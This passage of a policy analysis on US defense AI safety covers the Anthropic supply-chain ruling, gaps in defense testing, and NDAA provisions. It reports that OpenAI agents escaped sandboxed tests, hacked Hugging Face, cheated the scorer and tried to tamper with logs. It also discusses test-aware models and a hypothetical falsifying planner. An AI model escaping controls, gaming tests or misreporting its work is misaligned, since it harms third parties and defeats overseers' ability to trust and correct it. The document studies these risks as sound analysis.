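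Judge Gregory Katsas held for the D.C. Circuit majority that Anthropic "manipulated" Claude within the meaning of the law by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department did not have to show a bad motive. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions," but wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported. Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably fear that the company "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions."

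This ruling brings the two meanings of safety into direct conflict. The department considers a model reliable if it performs any lawful task it receives, so it treats a refusal as a malfunction. The developer may see the same refusal as evidence that safety training worked.

According to Lin, the two limits at the center of the dispute were purely contractual, so the risk to those uses came mainly from what Anthropic might train into a later model. The majority's reading also applies well beyond Anthropic, since a developer that trains a model not to help make nerve agent has restricted its function too. AISI's draft guidance had encouraged developers to build safeguards against such misuse. The ruling doesn't outlaw this training, because a secretary of defense would still have to find a significant risk and conclude that no milder measure was reasonably available. But it gives suppliers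 a reason to worry about any refusal the department dislikes, including refusals that protect the public.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, a news report in Formosa Deportiva.

### The other suppliers, and the case in November 2026

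Hegseth told Amodei in February that the department had many other suppliers, which had never raised Anthropic's concerns and would never hold a veto. He was negotiating, so his description of competitors' positions is weak evidence of what their contracts contained. His January strategy, in which he ordered the "any lawful use" clause for every supplier, is better evidence of what the department wanted from them.

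OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI had just gained from Anthropic's loss, which is a reason to give his judgment less weight. A technical layer could in principle restrain a user or an agent more effectively than a contract, depending on what it blocks and who can turn it off.

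Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

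The court had not announced a decision on rehearing by then. The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

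## What the defense meaning covers and leaves out

The six cases cover malfunction thoroughly but barely mention deception by an AI system. In the table, "tests" means that a text requires, recommends or reports a check for the hazard. "Names" means that it mentions the hazard, or a safeguard against it, without such a check. Misuse includes careless or mistaken use. Deception means that a system misleads the people who use or test it. It does not include an enemy fooling the system with decoys.

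The Task Force Lima column includes the rules and exercises that followed the task force. The memorandum column covers only the memorandum's rules for agencies' own use of AI. The contracts aren't public, so their column is based on CDAO's announcement and Anthropic's usage policy.

| Hazard | Weapons directive | Responsible AI Toolkit | Task Force Lima | 2024 memorandum | AISI's tasks | 2025 contracts |
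|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Tests | Tests | Tests | Tests | Silent | Silent |
| Misuse by operators | Tests | Tests | Names | Names | Tests | Names |
| Adversary attack | Tests | Tests | Names | Names | Names | Silent |
| Bias | Names | Tests | Tests | Tests | Names | Silent |
| Overreliance | Silent | Names | Names | Names | Silent | Silent |
| Dangerous capabilities | Silent | Silent | Silent | Names | Tests | Silent |
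| Unauthorized action | Tests | Names | Silent | Names | Names | Silent |
| Deception | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Names | Silent |
| Loss of control | Names | Names | Silent | Names | Names | Silent |

Only the weapons directive requires testers to look for unauthorized actions, and it doesn't apply to other systems. The only mention of deception is in a footnote in AISI's draft guidance. Most entries for loss of control refer to a way to switch a system off.

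The gap on overreliance is more surprising, because overreliance is an ordinary reliability problem. A tester could plant known errors in 100 summaries and count how many the users catch, but none of the six texts requires this. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. Before GenAI.mil launched, perhaps 80,000 people in the department had used AI.

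### What a clean test record can establish

After n independent trials without a failure, a tester can find the highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at 95 percent confidence, by setting the chance of such a clean run equal to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. A system that really failed 1 percent of the time would get through 300 trials without a failure only about one time in 20.

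That is a modest assurance. If the Army used the convoy planner 10,000 times a year, a 1 percent failure rate would mean 100 failures.

The calculation also requires independent trials. If testers run 30 scenarios ten times each, and the planner does nearly the same thing in every run of a scenario, they learn little more from the 300 runs than they would from 30. The bound then rises to almost 10 percent.

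A more serious problem for detecting misalignment is that the bound holds only if use resembles the test. Suppose the planner falsifies delivery records only when it can't meet its schedule honestly. If every test schedule is achievable, the planner can pass 300 trials, or 300,000, without falsifying anything. In a war with broken bridges and too few trucks, one schedule in five might be impossible, and the planner could then falsify a fifth of its reports. Some models can also recognize a test and behave better in it than in real use, so even realistic trials may not produce representative results.

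Testers must also decide what counts as a failure. If they score the planner by the records it keeps, falsified records will look like excellent performance. OpenAI described a real case in a technical report in August 2026. In training, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without looking at the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely later. A reliability test that used the same score would have counted the copying as a success.

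Testers can do better by giving the planner impossible schedules and comparing its records with where the trucks actually went. But this only works for the kinds of misbehavior they have thought of, and a more capable agent has more ways to misbehave.

### Khlaaf and West's charge of "safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think the defense tradition has the stricter idea of safety and that the AI industry has weakened it. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accused AI companies and "AI safety" organizations of keeping the terms of safety engineering while changing their meaning. They called this "safety revisionism" and argued that it helps unproven systems get into military use.

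Khlaaf and West begin their argument with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first methods of risk analysis. Starr held that a society has to decide how much risk it will accept from a technology before engineers can show that the technology is safe enough. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought the technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both design the tests and decide which results are acceptable.

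They contrast this with safety integrity levels, which engineers use to grade how rarely a protective system may fail when needed. The lowest level allows between one and ten failures in 100 demands, and the highest between one and ten in 100,000. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure would only just reach the second-lowest level, and reaching even the looser end of the highest would take about 30,000.

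Khlaaf and West's best example of a changed meaning is the "safety case." Engineers traditionally use this term for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in a defined environment. Khlaaf and West say Google DeepMind's safety framework uses safety cases to set targets, when a safety case should show that a system meets an existing target. They also criticize proposals for developers to argue that a model won't "undermine" their safety measures or cause a "catastrophe," because the proposals don't define or quantify these terms.

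Khlaaf and West have a similar complaint about general benchmarks. They see little value in a model's score on puzzles when the military wants to know whether the model can help select targets. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf and West fault Task Force Lima for evaluating capabilities instead of applying the department's own safety methods, and they criticize its replacement by a cell devoted to "rapid user-centric experimentation."

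The record supports much of this criticism. None of the published texts in the six cases sets a maximum failure rate, and the sample limits in CDAO's risk guide are loose. But the criticism of Task Force Lima goes too far, because CDAO hired Scale AI to build tests around particular military jobs. Johnson's 2025 slides also list a mapping from the Responsible AI Toolkit to the department's system safety standard, though the mapping doesn't require anyone to follow the standard.

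Khlaaf and West also argue that talk of alignment has made safety easier to dismiss. They quote Vice President JD Vance, who said building things such as "reliable power plants" would win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not. As they point out, power plants are reliable because of safety engineering. Vance seems to have had a different kind of safety in mind, which supports their point that the word has become confusing.

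The paper's definition of safety is broader than reliability because it includes harm from what a system is designed to do as well as harm from its failures. But the paper treats concern about models acting autonomously as "speculative" and too hard to verify to belong in a safety assessment, a position that has become harder to defend since April 2025.

### General agents and the defense reply

Alignment researchers have a different criticism of defense assurance. An assurance case for a bounded use covers only what the developers expect a system to do in that use, but a general agent may do something outside its assignment because it helps finish the job. The convoy planner, for example, might break into the delivery database.

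Some national security analysts share part of this concern. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper for CNAS, Egan, Michaels and Withers listed potential loss of control alongside automated cyberattacks and biological risks. They wanted CAISI to lead the government's work on AI risks and argued, in terms Sullivan might have used, that managing risk is a prerequisite for progress. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, went further in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024), praising the memorandum but saying the government should move from voluntary commitments to compulsory requirements.

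The defense reply appears more in policy than in any one essay. The department gives a system a defined use, holds a commander responsible for it and keeps a way to shut it down. Officials add that going slowly is also dangerous. Stanley acknowledged in September 2026 that any new technology carries risks, but he called slowing down "unilateral disarmament" in the competition with China.

Emil Michael made a related argument to senators that May, after Senator Joni Ernst asked whether oversight was keeping pace with the department's autonomous warfare group. The group's budget request had gone from $225 million to $55 billion in a year. Michael said that Directive 3000.09 "absolutely needs updating," according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He wanted the policy to recognize that autonomous systems carry different levels of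 risk, and gave mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and space-based missile interceptors as examples.

This reply is convincing for systems that can do only a few things. The truck classifier can mislabel a picture but can't look for a way onto another network. A loitering munition can hit the wrong truck, but the limits on its area and flight time restrict the damage even if its developers have misunderstood what it learned. Such limits are much harder to set for an agent that can write and run software.

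### Language models in simulated crises

Published wargame experiments are one way to test how models behave when they can choose their own actions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries. Each turn, the countries chose from a list of actions ranging from peaceful talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, with starting scenarios that included a neutral one with no crisis under way.

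All five models escalated in some runs, often through arms races, and the escalation was hard to predict. In rare cases a model launched nuclear weapons. The most extreme behavior came from a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, which suggests that such training affects escalation.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who included some of the same researchers, presented a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to simulated teams run by language models. The models' responses broadly matched the experts' but differed in particular actions, and could be more aggressive.

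These results are useful to Khlaaf and West because the researchers tested models in something like the proposed use, and the models did poorly in ways a general benchmark would have missed. The results are weaker evidence of misalignment, because a model that escalates may be pursuing victory, imitating the many dramatic crises in its training data or treating the exercise as a game. The models are also several generations old, and no general would put one in charge of a country. The defense reply is fairly convincing here if the model only advises an officer who knows the subject, but less so if the officer is tired and has come to trust the model, which is again the problem of overreliance.

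### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provided more direct evidence, because the agents did real harm outside an experiment. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off, on computers that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents got out and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to their test.

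Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." The tasks were meant to measure whether a model could find and exploit a weakness by itself, but many agents tried to get credit another way. This is specification gaming, the same fault the convoy planner had, in a system that was also good at breaking into networks. The agents escaped OpenAI's controls for a time, but they stayed focused on their test, and OpenAI eventually stopped them.

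Three outside researchers examined part of the record during a visit to OpenAI that lasted six days in all, and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment, had used an unapproved message board. The agents developed a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

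OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of the earlier warning signs.

That account fits the earlier point about impossible schedules. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones agents discussed on the message board. The longer an agent could work on a task, the more likely it was to join the discussion. A tester who looked only at the average result, or who had first removed the impossible tasks, might have seen very little of this behavior.

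The defense reply relies on bounded uses, human command and shutdown. The incident bears on each of these:

- **Bounded use.** OpenAI had defined the use narrowly and tried to enforce the limits with technical barriers. The agents found ways through the barriers.
- **Human command.** A team at OpenAI noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On June 27, other staff traced suspicious activity to the hacking test and decided that they didn't need to stop it. On July 5 responders found a serious break-in and took the affected service offline, but the tests resumed two days later.
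- **Shutdown.** OpenAI detected the activity that led it to Hugging Face on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. It began containing the agents the next day and had reportedly shut down the whole family of models by July 23, then found one more version running on July 29.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The switch worked once people decided to use it. A similar delay with a convoy planner might mean days of missing ammunition, while a weapon could do all its harm within seconds.

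OpenAI's report also contains evidence for the defense side. The company called the incident an "outlier scenario" and said the models had run without the protections in its customers' versions. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make the models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A separate reviewing system, run on records of the incident, would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. If these results hold up, the controls around a model matter a great deal, and an organization can improve them without knowing what goals the model has learned.

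The company measured this itself, after the fact and on a single kind of test. The result wouldn't necessarily apply to a military network that uses different software. The Pentagon would have to check each system to see whether its agents have protections like ChatGPT's. Calling the behavior an "outlier" is also generous, since staff had seen it weeks earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported that the company concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

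Khlaaf and West could point out that many of the failures were familiar. Agents shared login credentials, alerts reached people who didn't grasp their importance, and one compromised service gave access to others. OpenAI's remedies include giving each system as little access as possible and using several independent barriers, which security engineers have recommended for decades. Following all of that advice would have made OpenAI's models much less dangerous, but they would still have looked for forbidden ways to score well.

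One of the investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get." "Warning shot" seems fair, but the rest is a forecast about future models that one incident can't confirm.

### Defense research on alignment

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the department's more speculative research, ran a program called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. It developed defenses against misleading inputs, such as an altered image that causes a classifier to misidentify an object. Despite its name, the program belongs in the table under adversary attack rather than deception, because the enemy is doing the deceiving.

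In the Moment, a DARPA program announced in 2022, comes closer to alignment. Its researchers try to measure how closely an algorithm's choices match those of trusted human experts in situations with no agreed right answer, such as deciding which wounded soldier to treat first. Treating alignment as something measurable is an advance on using the word to mean compliance with a policy. But the tests can only sample possible cases, so an algorithm can match a surgeon in every practice case and then depart from the surgeon's judgment in an untested one.

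Another program, AI Quantified, seeks mathematical guarantees about when a model will have a given ability. Such a guarantee could cover situations that testers never sampled. It would be most useful for large language models, which are also the hardest to prove anything about. It would not establish how a model tends to use its abilities.

### The 2026 defense authorization act

Congress has gone further than the Pentagon in planning for systems that people might struggle to control. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets defense policy, and the fiscal 2026 version became law on December 18, 2025. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) orders a committee of senior officials to prepare for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence."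 The section doesn't define that term, which usually refers to AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

The committee must propose guardrails that keep appropriate human decision-making "to the extent practical." It must also assess the effects on commanders, including their ability to override AI through "technical, policy, or other operational controls." This is the clearest reference to control of advanced AI in the department's recent legislation. However, Congress asked only for a strategy and an assessment and did not require any system to have an override. The section mentions misuse but not misalignment or deception.

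The deputy secretary of defense must report the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part. The law required the committee to exist by April 1, but Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign of it by June 30. They noted that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget and that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. In March, Senator Jim Banks had asked the department for a briefing on its plans. The committee expires at the end of 2027.

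Four other sections deal with nearer problems:

| Section | What it requires | Relevance to misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1513 | A security framework for AI, covering insider threats, poisoned data and tampering | Could limit what a misbehaving agent can reach, though its named threats are people |
| 1533 | A team led by CDAO to write a standard way of assessing AI models | Depends on whether the team includes tests for unrequested actions |
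| 1534 | A task force on "sandboxes," isolated computing environments for training and experiments | Assumes that the isolation works |
| 1061 | Written notice to Congress within 30 days of a waiver under the weapons directive | Reveals a skipped review without restoring it |

Section 1533 has the most potential. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists performance standards, testing procedures, security and compliance with the ethical principles among the things the assessment framework must cover. A willing team could add impossible tasks and checks for falsified records. But the framework isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems with it, by which time companies will have released several more generations of models.

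Congress also defined a "major" system as one with at least 500 users a year, and excluded systems used only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warned that this could leave out some of the most powerful systems. The Hugging Face incident illustrates their concern, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and it did the damage during a test. The law wouldn't have applied to OpenAI's laboratory, but a similar prototype in a Pentagon laboratory would be exempt from the required assessments.

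Section 1513 requires the department to weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues doubted that the department would give both equal attention, given that the 2026 strategy put speed ahead of waiting for perfect alignment.

The House version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would create a program to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Such a program might have helped at OpenAI, where different teams saw pieces of the problem weeks apart. The bill would also set up a way to deploy new models faster. In October 2026, a bipartisan group of senators proposed reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for the department's large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD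 to expand its oversight*.

Any of these measures would need staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found the office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026.
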